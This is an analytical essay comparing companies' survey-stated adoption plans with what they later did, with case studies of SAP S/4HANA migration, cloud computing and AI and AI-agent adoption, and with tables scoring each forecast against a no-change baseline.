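Newness is the factor most relevant to AI. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, scored 28 communication and entertainment products on how new they seemed to people who intended to buy them. A product scored high if it let people do new things, required them to change their habits, and had uncertain benefits. People were less likely to intend to buy the newest products within six months, and those who did intend to were less likely to follow through. The gap in follow-through between new and familiar products widened as the months passed.

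Alexander argues that people think mostly about benefits when a purchase is far off and about practical difficulties when it is close. In his illustration, a familiar product has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, while a very new one has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3. If benefits count double when the purchase is far off, both products have a net score of 1. If costs count double when it is close, the familiar product falls to −1 and the new one to −4.

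The products that seemed newest in 2004 included blogging, television streamed to a computer and mobile phones with text messaging. All later became common, so poor follow-through over six months is weak evidence about how far a technology will eventually spread.

Asking people about their intentions can change what they do, which researchers call the question–behaviour effect. In 1993, Morwitz and two co-authors found that people who had answered a question about whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer later bought more of them than people who had not. One explanation is that the question brings thoughts about the product to mind, and people then act on them. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (2016), by Spangenberg, Kareklas, Devezer and colleagues, combines results from experiments on the effect.

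If executives react in the same way, companies that are regularly surveyed about AI may adopt it slightly sooner than other companies. A survey covers too few companies for this to change national adoption much. But in a study that follows the same companies over time, plans would come true more often than they do elsewhere.

### How much of this applies to companies?

Manski's limits apply to executives answering for their companies as much as to households. He notes that they hold for any yes-or-no prediction, including an economist's forecast of whether unemployment will rise.

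The follow-through rates measured for households do not apply to companies. A household typically buys one car, and the person answering the survey often helps choose it, whereas a company can adopt AI in one department and reject it in another, and the people who decide may never have seen the questionnaire. Formal budgets may make a company's plans firmer than a household's, but approval, purchasing and training may also take longer. Juster's finding about non-intenders is more likely to apply to companies, because it depends mainly on how many non-intenders there are. When most companies say they don't plan to adopt AI, even a low adoption rate among those companies adds a lot to the total.

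### Why companies depart from their plans

Morwitz's review gives reasons why consumers don't do what they said they would. Someone who planned to buy a car may lose their job or find that the new model is delayed, while someone who had no plan to buy one may have an accident and need a replacement. The table sorts the likely reasons companies depart from their plans by whether they push the outcome above or below the plan. Some of them affect use and spending differently.

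| After the survey | AI use compared with plan | AI spending compared with plan |
|---|---|---|
| The person who controls the budget refuses or cuts the request | Below | Below |
| A pilot ends without wider use | Below | Below |
| The project runs late | Below at the deadline | Below now, perhaps above later |
| Prices fall | Above | Above or below |
| AI systems become more capable | Above | Usually above |
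| Another department buys its own tools | Above | Above |
| A supplier adds AI to software the company already has | Above | Little change, unless the supplier charges more |

Control of the budget matters most when the respondent is a technology manager who proposes projects for others to approve. Such a manager can sincerely report a plan that the finance department has never seen. A finance chief knows what the company has approved but may not know what each department is trying out.

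Pilots affect measures of any AI use differently from measures of use at scale. A company that stops a small trial before the next survey drops out of the count of AI users. If the trial continues but never grows, a forecast that the company would use AI was right, but a forecast that it would use AI at scale was wrong.

Price cuts can make a spending forecast wrong even when the company does exactly what it planned. Suppose it expects to buy 1,000 licences at $30 a month and the price halves. If it still buys 1,000, it spends half what it planned, so the realisation ratio is 0.5. If it buys 3,000 because they are cheaper, the ratio is 1.5.

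Executives find it even harder to predict the adoption of AI added to software their company already uses, because the supplier decides whether to add it. Whether the company then counts as an AI user depends on whether employees use the feature and whether the respondent recognises it as AI. Management's answers can also miss AI tools that employees use without approval.

Early in a technology's spread, most companies don't expect to use it, so even a small share of them adopting it can offset the companies that planned to and didn't. If 20% of companies expect to use AI and a quarter of those fail to, adoption falls 5 percentage points short of the forecast. Adoption by one in 16 of the remaining 80% would make up the shortfall. Once most companies use AI, fewer are left to adopt it, and those that abandon it can outnumber new users.

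Some of these causes also affect many companies at once, which violates Manski's assumption that unexpected events affect each company independently. If a supplier switched on an AI feature in software that 70% of companies use, and employees at those companies began using it, adoption could pass the 60% limit in the earlier example within weeks. A new legal restriction or a serious security failure could push it below 10% just as quickly.

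## Did surveys foresee the spread of ERP systems and cloud computing?

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's accounts, stock, orders and staff records in one system. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of using the company's own machines. While both were spreading, survey organisations asked managers when and how extensively they planned to adopt them. These plans are more like plans for AI than machinery budgets are, because adopting such a system changes how people work and most respondents had never done it before.

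### The year-2000 boom

The first boom in ERP came in the late 1990s. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have failed on 1 January 2000, so some companies replaced them with an ERP system instead of repairing them. Growth in suppliers' licence sales slowed sharply in 1999, once most companies had either bought a new system or fixed the old one.

Licence sales can't show whether companies carried out the ERP plans they made in the 1990s. A supplier records a sale around the time the customer signs, but installation may take another year or two. Sales can also fall while the number of companies running ERP keeps rising, just as car sales can fall while more households own a car. The deadline also pulled purchases forward. A survey could therefore have been right about how many companies would have ERP by 2002 and still have been useless for predicting sales in any single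 year. A fair test needs similar companies to report their plans first and their use later, and sales figures include neither.

### SAP's customers and S/4HANA

A better test began in 2015, when the German company SAP launched S/4HANA, a new ERP system. ASUG, the Americas' SAP Users' Group, reminded its members that standard support for the previous system, the Business Suite, was due to end in 2025. These companies already depended on SAP and had a deadline, so their plans should have been more accurate than plans for an unfamiliar technology.

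DSAG, the user group for German-speaking countries, asks its members about the move almost every year. In its 2017 survey, 2% were using S/4HANA and a third expected to have switched within three years, according to E3 Magazine's *Business Suite or S/4 Hana?* (2017). Three years later, only 10% of 288 companies had done so. That figure comes from DSAG's *The switch to S/4HANA is complete* (2020), a title that refers to investment plans, in which S/4HANA had overtaken the old system. The share of the expected rise that happened was

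(10 − 2) ÷ (33 − 2) = 26%.

A no-change forecast would have been 8 points too low. The members' plans were 23 points too high.

Plans from early 2019 look much more accurate at first. Färbinger (2019), in *DSAG Investment Report 2019*, reports that 3% of companies had switched to S/4HANA, 5% wanted to that year, 39% in the next three years and 30% later. If the plans held, 47% would have switched by early 2022. DSAG (2022) found that 32% used S/4HANA on their own premises, 6% in a private cloud (computing capacity reserved for one company) and 2% in a public cloud. Some companies may have used more than one version, so the total was between 32% and 40%. On this count, 66% to 84% of the expected rise happened, and the plans were much more accurate than a forecast of no change.

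But DSAG had changed its question. In 2019 it asked whether companies had moved from the old system to the new one, and in 2022 it asked which systems they used. Almost half of the companies with on-premises S/4HANA were still running the old system too, which DSAG (2022) attributed to the complexity of the transition. That leaves about 17% running on-premises S/4HANA without the old system. Even if every cloud user had also finished the move, the total would be 25%, and the increase would be half as large as expected. By this stricter measure, the plans were no more accurate than a forecast of no change.

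The next set of plans had a similar result. In the survey that ended in January 2020, 10% had switched to S/4HANA, 9% expected to that year and 40% expected to over three years. If these groups do not overlap, expected use for early 2023 was 59%. DSAG (2023) found 41% using S/4HANA on their own premises. The rise from 10% to 41% was 63% of the expected rise, before counting cloud users. The share using the old system was 79%, slightly higher than the year before, so a large number of companies had added the new system without yet removing the old one.

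Plans for the coming year did not predict switching reliably better than three-year plans. In 2018, 5% of companies planned to switch that year, but the share that had switched stayed at 3%. In 2019, another 5% planned to switch, and the share rose by 7 points. In 2020, 9% planned to, and it rose by 4 points. Over the three years, the planned switches added up to 19 points, and the share rose by 11. The results for single years mean little because, with 288 replies, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way on a figure of 10%.

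### Why the move took longer

In February 2020, just after DSAG's survey closed, SAP moved the deadline by extending standard support to 2027. KPMG's *Flexibel und zukunftssicher mit S/4HANA* (2023) explains that support can continue until 2030 under certain conditions. E3 Magazine's *Upgrade* argues that the extension took the pressure off SAP's customers. It may have slowed the companies that answered in 2019 and 2020, but it cannot explain the first miss, because the three years that members had given themselves in 2017 were already over.

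Project overruns explain some of the delay. E3 Magazine reports a survey in which projects took 30% longer than planned on average, and fewer than one in ten of the companies that had finished did so on schedule. ASUG puts the average transition at about a year and a half, so a 30% overrun would add roughly five months. But DSAG's members didn't reach the level they had expected for early 2020 until around early 2022, so most of the two-year delay must have come from companies starting late.

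American survey answers fit this explanation. In 2019, 56% of ASUG's respondents were planning the move but had taken no concrete steps, according to TechTarget's *SAP S/4HANA migration still just a plan for most customers*. ASUG's *Growing Adoption of SAP S/4HANA* (2019) reports that most of those waiting were putting other projects first, and some thought the move was too expensive. These companies may have sincerely intended to move, but they had not yet had to find the staff or the money.

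Budgets in the German-speaking survey were an earlier warning sign. In 2017 a third of members expected to switch within three years, but only 16% planned to invest heavily in S/4HANA. By 2019 the share expecting to switch within three years had risen by six points, but the share making major investments was only 14%. Färbinger concluded that spring that many customers would miss the 2025 deadline. He used the same survey as people who quoted members' plans to switch, but he gave more weight to how few projects were finished.

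Late projects also tend to cost more. In the survey of overruns, a quarter of the companies that had completed the move exceeded their budgets by a very large margin, and another 40% by a large one. A forecast based on these companies' original plans would have predicted adoption too early and underestimated project costs.

### How firm are the later counts?

The figures for actual adoption also come from surveys, and some of them fluctuate. The trade publisher SAPinsider found that 8% of its respondents were live on S/4HANA in 2019, 17% in 2020 and 24% in 2021, the last from only 169 replies (SAPinsider, 2021). SAPinsider's *SAP S/4HANA Migration 2025* (2025) gives 29% for 2022, 21% for 2023 and 2024, and 31% for 2025. Companies rarely return to an old ERP system after replacing it, so the fall in 2023 almost certainly reflects a change in who replied.

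DSAG's cloud figures are just as erratic. The share of its respondents using S/4HANA in a private cloud rose from 11% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to heise online's *SAP users*, then fell to 17% in 2026.

A swing of eight percentage points could overturn the favourable results for the 2019 and 2020 plans. The poor result for the 2017 plans is less likely to be overturned. Those plans would have been more accurate than a no-change forecast only if more than 17.5% of companies had switched by early 2020, and DSAG's figures were below that in 2019 (3%), 2020 (10%) and 2021 (14%).

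SAP's own customer counts avoid sampling error, but the choice of count matters. By July 2019, more than 11,500 customers had bought an S/4HANA licence, but only about 3,200 were live (SAP, 2019). Counting licences as adoption would have overstated use more than threefold. In the same presentation, SAP set a goal of moving up to 90% of its ERP customers to S/4HANA by 2025. By early 2026, 56% of DSAG's respondents were using S/4HANA on premises, and DSAG (2026) expected some companies to miss even the 2027 deadline and pay more for support.

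Several other surveys have no outcome to compare them with. In ASUG's *2024 Pulse of the SAP Customer Research* (2024), 47% of 766 respondents were live on S/4HANA or had started to move to it, and another 22% planned to do so within two years. ASUG combined these figures to report that 69% expected to have "implemented" S/4HANA by then, although a company that has started may not finish in two years. In a 2025 ASUG study sponsored by the consultancy BearingPoint, 56% of 168 members were live or moving. TechIntelPro's *Precisely Survey* (2025) reports that a survey by ASUG and the software vendor Precisely late that year found 59% fully or partly live. Both figures suggest that the plans were broadly on course, but neither survey covers the full two years or is closely comparable to the first.

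In 2020, a quarter of SAP user-group members in Britain and Ireland planned to move to S/4HANA within two years, according to Computer Weekly's *Quarter of UKISUG members plan S/4 Hana migration by 2022*. We can't check whether they did without a later count of the same members. A study by the consultancy Valantic can't be used to measure the outcome either, because its headline figure of 70%, given in IT Reseller's *Schweiz im DACH-Vergleich mit höchstem Anteil SAP-Umstellungen* (2026), combines companies that have finished the move with those still planning it.

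### Gartner's 43%

The best-known forecast of cloud adoption comes from Gartner's survey of 2,014 chief information officers, run from September to December 2010. According to Gartner's press release, 3% had the majority of their IT "in the cloud or on SaaS technologies", and 43% expected to within four years. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that the supplier runs and customers use over the internet.

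Gartner's *Reimagining IT* (2011), the report behind the release, is worded more loosely. It reports that almost half of the respondents expected to run most of their applications and infrastructure through "cloud technologies". Some may have meant private clouds in their own data centres, and the accuracy of their expectation depends heavily on whether those count.

Gartner ran later surveys close to the right date, but they didn't measure the share of chief information officers who ran most of their systems in the cloud. Gartner (2014) found that a quarter had made significant investments in public cloud by late 2013. Public cloud means services that a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft sells to many customers from shared machines. In the 2015 survey, Gartner (2015) found that public cloud was an option for most respondents' projects but the first choice to consider for only a small minority.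 Given these results, it would be odd if 43% already ran most of their systems there.

McKinsey, a consultancy, came closer to measuring cloud adoption. Its *IT as a service* describes a survey, conducted between September 2014 and March 2016, of more than 50 large organisations in Europe and North America, most of them in regulated industries such as banking. McKinsey's *Leaders and laggards in enterprise cloud infrastructure adoption* reports that these organisations had on average 19% of their server workloads in a public or private cloud, and that half of them had less than 5%.

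An average of 19% limits how many of these organisations could have been mainly in the cloud. If a share *s* of them had more than half of their workloads there, the average would be above *s* × 50%, even if all the others had none. So

*s* < 19% ÷ 50% = 38%.

This group could not have reached 43% even in the most lopsided case. But the group was small and cautious, and McKinsey counted servers, which excludes software bought as a service.

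451 Research surveyed more than 1,200 IT professionals in mid-2016, over a year after Gartner's four years were up. Its *Enterprise IT Executives Expect 60% Of Workloads Will Run In The Cloud* put SaaS at 14% of workloads and rented servers and storage (infrastructure as a service) at 6%. If these are averages across companies, the same arithmetic shows that fewer than 40% of companies could have had most of their workloads on the two combined. Including private clouds raises the average to 41%, which makes the limit too high to rule out the 43%. The 43% was therefore probably too high if Gartner's respondents meant public services. If they meant any kind of cloud, nobody measured the outcome.

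### A target that kept moving

The respondents in 2016 expected the share of workloads in any cloud to rise from 41% to 60% by mid-2018. In December 2017, 451 Research's *Nearly Seven in 10 Enterprises Will Have Multi-Cloud or Hybrid IT Environments* (2017) put the share at 45% and forecast 60% by 2019. It seems that only a fifth of the expected rise had happened in three quarters of the time, and that 451 Research had postponed its 60% forecast without saying so.

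But the second release counts only "hosted" cloud services, which would exclude private clouds on a company's own premises. Those held 14% of workloads in 2016, and respondents expected that share to stay flat. Subtracting 14 points from each of the earlier figures gives a starting level of 27% and an expected level of 46%. The 45% reported in late 2017 would then mean that 95% of the expected rise had happened with six months left in the forecast period. Whether the forecast was bad or excellent therefore depends on what the release meant by "hosted".

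451 Research has repeatedly asked companies a different question, where they run most of their computing, and the answers give a longer record. The table shows the share that ran most of it outside their own data centres (off-premises) and the share that expected to be doing so about two years later. Except in the first row, the figures are 100% minus the share that named on-premises systems.

| Survey | Mainly off-premises at the time | Expected | By |
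|---|---|---|---|
| Published January 2018 | not given | 60% | end of 2019 |
| Mid-2019 | 43% | 65% | mid-2021 |
| Early 2022 | 50% | 64% | early 2024 |
| Early 2023 | 48% | 53% | early 2025 |

The four rows come, in order, from 451 Research's *New IT World Order revealed as 60% of enterprises shift to off-premises* (2018), Posey's *On-premises mission-critical workloads* (2019), Posey and Nocerino's *From Public Cloud to Cloud Operating Models* (2022), and Posey's *Existing and net-new workloads are mostly cloud-bound* (2023). Respondents to the 2018 survey expected about 60% of enterprises to be mainly off-premises by the end of 2019, but more than three years after that date the share was still below 50%. In each of the first three surveys, respondents expected the big shift to happen in about two years.

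Public cloud services, however, appear to have spread faster than companies expected, even though companies were slow to leave their own data centres. In mid-2019, 22% of organisations ran most of their computing on public cloud services, and 40% expected to by 2021. In early 2022 the share was 47%, with 26% on rented infrastructure and development platforms and 21% on SaaS. Both could happen because about a quarter of organisations in 2019 expected to rely mainly on other off-premises arrangements, such as private clouds hosted by a supplier, but only 4% did by 2022.

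Some of that collapse may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2022, 451 Research stopped sorting systems mainly by location and asked instead how modern they were, so a company with a hosted private cloud had no obvious answer to choose. The change also makes an earlier forecast untestable. 451 Research (2018) found that 28% of organisations ran most of their workloads in private clouds of some kind in mid-2018 and that 38% expected to by 2020, but the later surveys have no such category.

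The respondents also changed. The 2022 survey covered only decision-makers familiar with cloud technology, while the 2023 figures come from a sister survey about IT in general. From 2022 to 2023, the share relying mainly on rented public infrastructure fell from 26% to 16%, and the share relying on SaaS rose from 21% to 28%. Posey reports that public cloud adoption had levelled off somewhat, but a real fall of ten points in a year is hard to believe.

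In McKinsey's survey of about 800 IT executives, 77% of companies ran at least one type of workload on traditional infrastructure in 2015, and only 43% planned to by 2018, according to CIO Dive. Nobody seems to have checked whether the companies carried out these plans. 451 Research's figures can't show whether they did, because a company may run most of its systems in the cloud and still keep one workload on traditional infrastructure.

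### Revenue and official statistics

Providers' revenue shows that the chief information officers of 2010 were right about the direction of cloud computing. *Digital Transformation Opportunity for Service Providers* (Posey, 2017) reports that sales of rented infrastructure, development platforms and infrastructure software grew from $1.7 billion in 2010 to $12.3 billion in 2014. This sevenfold growth doesn't show that companies had moved most of their systems to the cloud, because revenue also rises when many customers each move a little.

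Official statistics usually count a company as a cloud user if it buys any cloud service. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 19% of companies with ten or more employees used the cloud in 2014 and 45% in 2023. Gartner's 43% would have been a misleading guide to businesses in general, but the 19% does not refute its respondents' forecast, because most of them worked for far larger organisations.

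Forecasts of cloud revenue, by contrast, were too low. In late 2017, 451 Research expected the whole market for cloud computing as a service to reach $53.3 billion in 2021. Amazon's cloud division alone had sales of $62.2 billion that year. The forecast came from analysts, not a survey of customers' plans, but it shows that spending on a technology can exceed expectations even while companies give up their old systems more slowly than they expected.

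### Right direction, wrong date

| Survey | Asked | Now → expected | For | Outcome | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAG, switched to S/4HANA | 2017 | 2% → 33% | early 2020 | 10% | Good |
| DSAG, same | early 2019 | 3% → 47% | early 2022 | 32–40% use it; 17–25% without the old system | Fair: question changed |
| DSAG, same | around January 2020 | 10% → 59% | early 2023 | at least 41% use it | Fair: question changed |
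| Gartner, most IT in the cloud | late 2010 | 3% → 43% | late 2014 | no matching figure | No verdict |
| 451 Research, workloads in any cloud | mid-2016 | 41% → 60% | mid-2018 | 45% in hosted cloud, late 2017 | Poor: private clouds left out |
| 451 Research, mainly off-premises | published January 2018 | not given → 60% | end of 2019 | 43% in mid-2019 | Fair: similar wording |
| 451 Research, mainly public cloud | mid-2019 | 22% → 40% | mid-2021 | 47% in early 2022 | Poor: categories changed |
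| McKinsey, any traditional infrastructure | 2015 | 77% → 43% | 2018 | no matching figure | No verdict |

Wherever the outcome is known, use of the technology moved in the direction respondents expected, but their dates were less accurate. Companies reached the level expected in DSAG's 2017 plans about two years late. If Gartner's respondents meant public cloud, and if 451 Research's samples are a fair substitute, companies reached the expected 43% some time between mid-2019 and early 2022, about five to seven years late.

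A short delay can cause a large error in the forecast level when a technology is spreading quickly. The error is roughly

delay in years × yearly growth in use.

Adoption among DSAG's members rose from 10% in early 2020 to at least 32% in early 2022, or at least 11 points a year. At 11 points a year, a two-year delay produces an error of 22 points, close to the 23 points by which the 2017 plans missed. An investor, or a supplier hiring staff, can lose as much money by acting two years early as by being wrong about the technology.

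A fair test of a forecast also has to set the acceptable delay in advance. Without a time limit, any prediction that use will rise to some level eventually comes true if the technology keeps spreading, and until then nobody can tell whether the forecast is late or wrong. For example, the expectation that 60% of organisations would be mainly off-premises was more than three years overdue in early 2023, and the share was hardly moving.

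### The technologies people remember

ERP and cloud computing are familiar examples because they succeeded. If companies had abandoned the cloud, Gartner's 43% would attract little interest today. When the examples are technologies that later became common, old surveys that predicted growth are bound to have gotten the direction right.

A fairer method is to check every technology in one old questionnaire. In the 2017 slides from 451 Research, 49% of respondents gave a high rating to containers, a way of packaging software that has since become standard in cloud computing. Nanotechnology was rated highly by 49% as well, and 3D printing by 48%. In the survey published in January 2018, 12% named blockchain, a shared digital ledger, as one of their top IT priorities for the year, although very few companies were using it. Like Gartner's rankings, these answers cannot be scored as forecasts,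 but they show that executives' enthusiasm was a poor guide to which technologies would last.

Selection also affects the S/4HANA figures. A company that switches from SAP to a competitor will probably leave the user group and stop answering its surveys. If it had planned to adopt S/4HANA, later surveys will miss its failure to do so, and the share of remaining members using the system will rise even if no more companies adopt it.

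## What became of the AI plans reported by consultancies and research firms?

Gartner asks chief information officers similar questions about AI every year, so readers can compare the plans in one survey with the deployments in the next. But its press releases use two definitions of adoption, and readers who combine them will greatly overstate how fast AI spread.

### From 4% to 37% in a year?

In February 2018 Gartner put AI adoption at 4%. Less than a year later, Gartner (2019) put it at 37%, up from 25% in 2018, which contradicts the earlier figure of 4%.

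The higher series includes plans to deploy AI as well as actual deployments. The 2019 release describes its earliest figure, 10% four years before, as the share of respondents who "had deployed AI or would do so shortly". Gartner (2017) defined the 25% figure in much the same way. Elliot's slides show what the totals contain.

| Answer | 2018 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Already invested and deployed | 4% | 14% |
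| Short-term planning, actively experimenting | 21% | 23% |
| Medium- or long-term planning, actively experimenting | 25% | 25% |
| On the radar, no action planned | 35% | 29% |
| No interest | 14% | 9% |

The first two rows add up to 25% and 37%. The share that had actually deployed AI rose from 4% to 14%. The 2019 release also says that deployment "tripled", which roughly fits the rise from 4% to 14% but not the rise from 25% to 37%.

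Gartner conducts each survey the year before the one in its name, so these answers date from 2017 and 2018. If "short-term" means within about a year, the 2017 respondents' plans would have raised AI deployment from 4% to 25% by 2018. It rose to 14%, which is 10 of the expected 21 percentage points, or 48%.

Plans fell further short the following year. *Gartner: The Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (scherlund, 2019), a blogger's repost of a PCMag article, reports that the Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular told a conference in October 2019 that 19% had deployed AI and that "something is stalling". Deployment had risen by 5 percentage points, only 22% of the 23-point rise implied by the previous year's plans.

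Neither test is exact, because "short-term planning" doesn't specify a date and the respondents change from year to year. The first survey also listed AI among other technologies, while the second covered only AI.

But about four years later, deployment was still below what respondents had expected. *What CIOs Need to Know About Deploying AI* (Hillery and Lewis, 2023) reports that one-third of chief information officers had deployed AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2018, respondents had expected deployment to reach 37% "shortly".

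In 2017, 50% of respondents had deployed AI or planned to at some point, including 46% who were still planning to. Five years later, the share that had deployed AI had risen by 29 percentage points, or 63% of the planned increase. Respondents' plans were more modest by then, and only another 15% expected to deploy AI within the next year.

### Plans for more AI, and for AI everywhere

Companies that already used AI made bolder plans. In December 2018, Gartner surveyed 106 members of its panel of IT and business professionals. Organisations working with AI had four projects on average and expected to have 35 by 2022 (Gartner, 2019). In its release, Gartner mentions six new projects in the first year and another 15 "within the next three years", which would bring the total to only 25. Gartner probably left out ten that respondents expected to add in the second year.

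These respondents were unusually familiar with AI. To take part, they had to know about AI projects that their organisation was running or planning. 59% said their organisation had deployed AI, compared with 14% in that year's much larger survey of chief information officers.

Gartner does not seem to have published a comparable count of projects for 2022. The closest follow-up is a late-2021 survey of 699 respondents whose organisations had deployed AI or intended to within three years. Gartner (2022) reports that 40% of these organisations had thousands of AI models, but one project can involve many models, so this doesn't show whether the average organisation reached 35 projects.

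In the same survey, an average of 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production, almost the same as the 53% Gartner had found in 2019. At that rate, an organisation with four working projects would have had to start nearly 60 pilots in three years to reach the planned 35.

The consultancy PwC asked instead about plans to use AI across the whole company. Its report *The six priority areas to unlock AI value in 2019* found that 20% of 1,000 US executives planned to do this in 2019. A year later, *Predicting AI's business priorities in 2020* found that only 4% of 1,062 executives planned to do it in 2020.

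It is tempting to read the fall from 20% to 4% as the failure of the 2019 plans, but it compares one year's plans with the next year's. A company that had completed its rollout in 2019 would no longer be planning one. The trade publication CFO (2019) lists all five answers that respondents could choose for 2020:

- investigating the use of AI (42%);
- running pilots in separate areas (23%);
- already using AI in multiple areas (18%);
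- planning to deploy it in multiple areas (13%);
- planning to deploy it across the company (4%).

A company that had carried out a company-wide plan would presumably have chosen "already implemented in multiple areas". If the two samples are comparable, at most about 18% of companies could have carried out such a plan. The true share was probably much lower, since a company using AI in only three of its 20 departments would have given the same answer.

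Both samples also included only companies that were already investigating or implementing AI, so the 20% and 4% figures do not apply to businesses in general. This restriction can make the share with company-wide plans fall even if no company has abandoned its plans, because companies that have just started investigating AI enter the sample without such plans.

PwC's own explanation was that executives had realised they needed to get the fundamentals right first. The main difficulties they reported included measuring the return on AI and getting a budget approved. The timing fits Gartner's figures, in which deployment had just grown much more slowly than planned.

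### The plateau before ChatGPT

McKinsey's yearly survey is useful as a history of AI adoption. In the survey, the share of companies using AI in at least one business function was 20% in 2017, 58% in 2019 and 50% in 2022. RTInsights' *McKinsey: AI Adoption Stagnating, Leaders Pulling Ahead* covered the 2022 results.

Between 2019 and 2022, adoption fell by eight points in McKinsey's survey and rose by about 14 in Gartner's. Some companies did cut back during the pandemic, with 16% in a poll reported by Gartner (2020) having suspended their AI investments and 7% having reduced them. But the two surveys show opposite trends, so at least part of the difference must come from who answered and what they counted as AI.

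After ChatGPT, McKinsey's adoption figure rose to 55% in 2023, 72% in early 2024 and 88% in mid-2025, far above the rates in official surveys, which include many small businesses. A forecast in 2022 that the figure would stay the same would have been 38 points too low by 2025. The figure probably jumped partly because AI had become much easier to adopt. Earlier plans often meant building or installing a system, but a company could now become a user by buying a few subscriptions.

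In an October 2023 release on Business Wire, Gartner reported that 9% of chief information officers had deployed generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and that 55% expected to within 24 months. If the two groups don't overlap, expected use by late 2025 was 64%. Dresner Advisory's *Generative and Agentic AI in 2026* found that 34% of organisations had generative AI in production at the end of 2025. On these figures, use rose by 25 percentage points, 45% of the expected 55-point increase.

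That comparison is weak, because Dresner surveyed different organisations and "production" may be a stricter standard than "deployed". The starting level is also uncertain. Gartner (2024) found that 29% of 644 respondents in the United States, Germany and Britain were using generative AI in the last quarter of 2023, more than three times the share it had announced in October 2023.

### Projects that end, and projects that stay small

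Some of the shortfall comes from abandoned projects. Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025, companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept, an early test of whether an idea works. It listed poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value as the reasons.

The analysts' prediction that 30% of projects would be abandoned was mild by past standards. If 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production in 2021, 46% didn't. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a project that hasn't reached production may still be running as a pilot. The 30% is also a forecast, so it should not be quoted as a measured rate of abandonment.

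AI projects that reach production don't always last. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of organisations with high AI maturity kept AI projects running for at least three years, compared with 20% of those with low maturity. Gartner assessed maturity through seven questions about how organisations plan and manage AI. Short-lived projects make forecasts of use at scale less accurate, but they affect forecasts of adoption less because a company that replaces one project with another still counts as an AI user.

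Executives were more cautious about AI projects already under way than in their plans for AI in general. In Deloitte's *2024 year-end Generative AI report*, most organisations were running 20 or fewer generative AI experiments, and over two-thirds expected to fully scale no more than 30% of them within the next three to six months. Respondents may have been more cautious because they could already see these projects' problems.

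Use at scale is still uncommon. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents between January and April 2026, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% had taken an "AI-first" approach or scaled AI across several business units. PwC's respondents had been more optimistic seven years earlier, when 20% expected to use AI across the whole company within a year.

The 22% can't show whether use at scale has grown or shrunk since Gartner's late-2021 survey, which found a third of organisations applying AI across several business units. For that survey, Gartner questioned only organisations that had deployed AI or intended to, and asked whether they were applying AI, not whether they had scaled it successfully.

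### Plans for AI agents

The most ambitious plans so far have been for AI agents. In May and June 2024, the consultancy Capgemini surveyed organisations that were at least exploring generative AI. Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of generative AI* (2024) reports that 10% were already using agents, 52% planned to within a year, another 30% planned to within two to three years and 7% had no plans. If the organisations had kept to these plans, 62% would have been using agents by mid-2025.

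In April 2025 Capgemini asked 1,522 executives which statement best described their organisation's adoption of AI agents (Capgemini Research Institute, 2025). Of these, 2% reported adoption at full scale and 12% at partial scale, while 23% said they were running pilots and 61% said they were exploring deployment.

The result depends on whether pilots count as use. Without pilots, use had risen from 10% to 14%, only 8% of the expected rise. With pilots, it had reached 37%, or 52% of the expected rise. Either reading is possible because the 2024 survey question was about "using" agents and didn't specify whether pilots counted. The second survey also came a month or two early, but that can't explain a shortfall of at least 25 points.

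Large American companies seem to have moved faster. In KPMG's quarterly survey of US business leaders, the share whose organisations had deployed agents rose to 33% in 2025 after two quarters at 11% (HRO Today). It reached 42% in the third quarter (Lichtenberg, 2025, *From 'fear factor' to 'cognitive fatigue'*). The third-quarter survey covered 130 leaders of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±8.5 points, so the rise from 11% is too large to be chance, but the rise from 33% to 42% could be.

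KPMG's figures for 2026 don't continue this series. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported in June that agent deployment was holding above 50%. In the next quarter's results (KPMG, 2026), 62% of organisations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents, up from 53%, so the June figure seems to include companies that were still building or testing. Treating the 42% for 2025 and the 62% for 2026 as one trend would be the same mistake as treating Gartner's 4% and 37% that way.

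KPMG's figures for more advanced use are also hard to reconcile. In its American survey, 6% of organisations had deployed systems of several cooperating agents in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and 25% in the third. But KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers 20 countries, had already reported in March that 27% were "orchestrating multiple agents" and another 32% were deploying and scaling agents. A small change in wording may explain much of the difference.

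In a Deloitte survey, 26% of leaders said their organisations were exploring AI agents to a large or very large extent. Like a ranking of priorities, this answer can't be used as a forecast.

The best test comes from Gartner, which surveyed 2,501 technology executives in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. Hyland, a software company that distributes the underlying research, adds in its *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* that 42% planned to deploy them within 12 months. Those plans implied that 59% would be using agents by mid-2026. In August 2026, Gartner reported 37%. Deployment had more than doubled in about a year, but the 20-point increase was only 48% of the 42 points planned.

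The table adds the error of each forecast, in percentage points, and the error of a no-change forecast made on the same day.

| Plans | Now → expected | Outcome | Survey's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, AI, 2017 | 4% → 25% | 14% | 11 | 10 |
| Gartner, AI, 2018 | 14% → 37% | 19% | 18 | 5 |
| Gartner, generative AI, 2023 | 9% → 64% | 34% (Dresner Advisory) | 30 | 25 |
| Capgemini, agents, 2024 | 10% → 62% | 14% at scale | 48 | 4 |
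| Capgemini, agents, 2024 | 10% → 62% | 37% with pilots | 25 | 27 |
| Gartner, agents, 2025 | 17% → 59% | 37% | 22 | 20 |

The plans were more accurate than a forecast of no change only if pilots are counted in Capgemini's survey, and then by just two points. The plans in every survey overstated growth.

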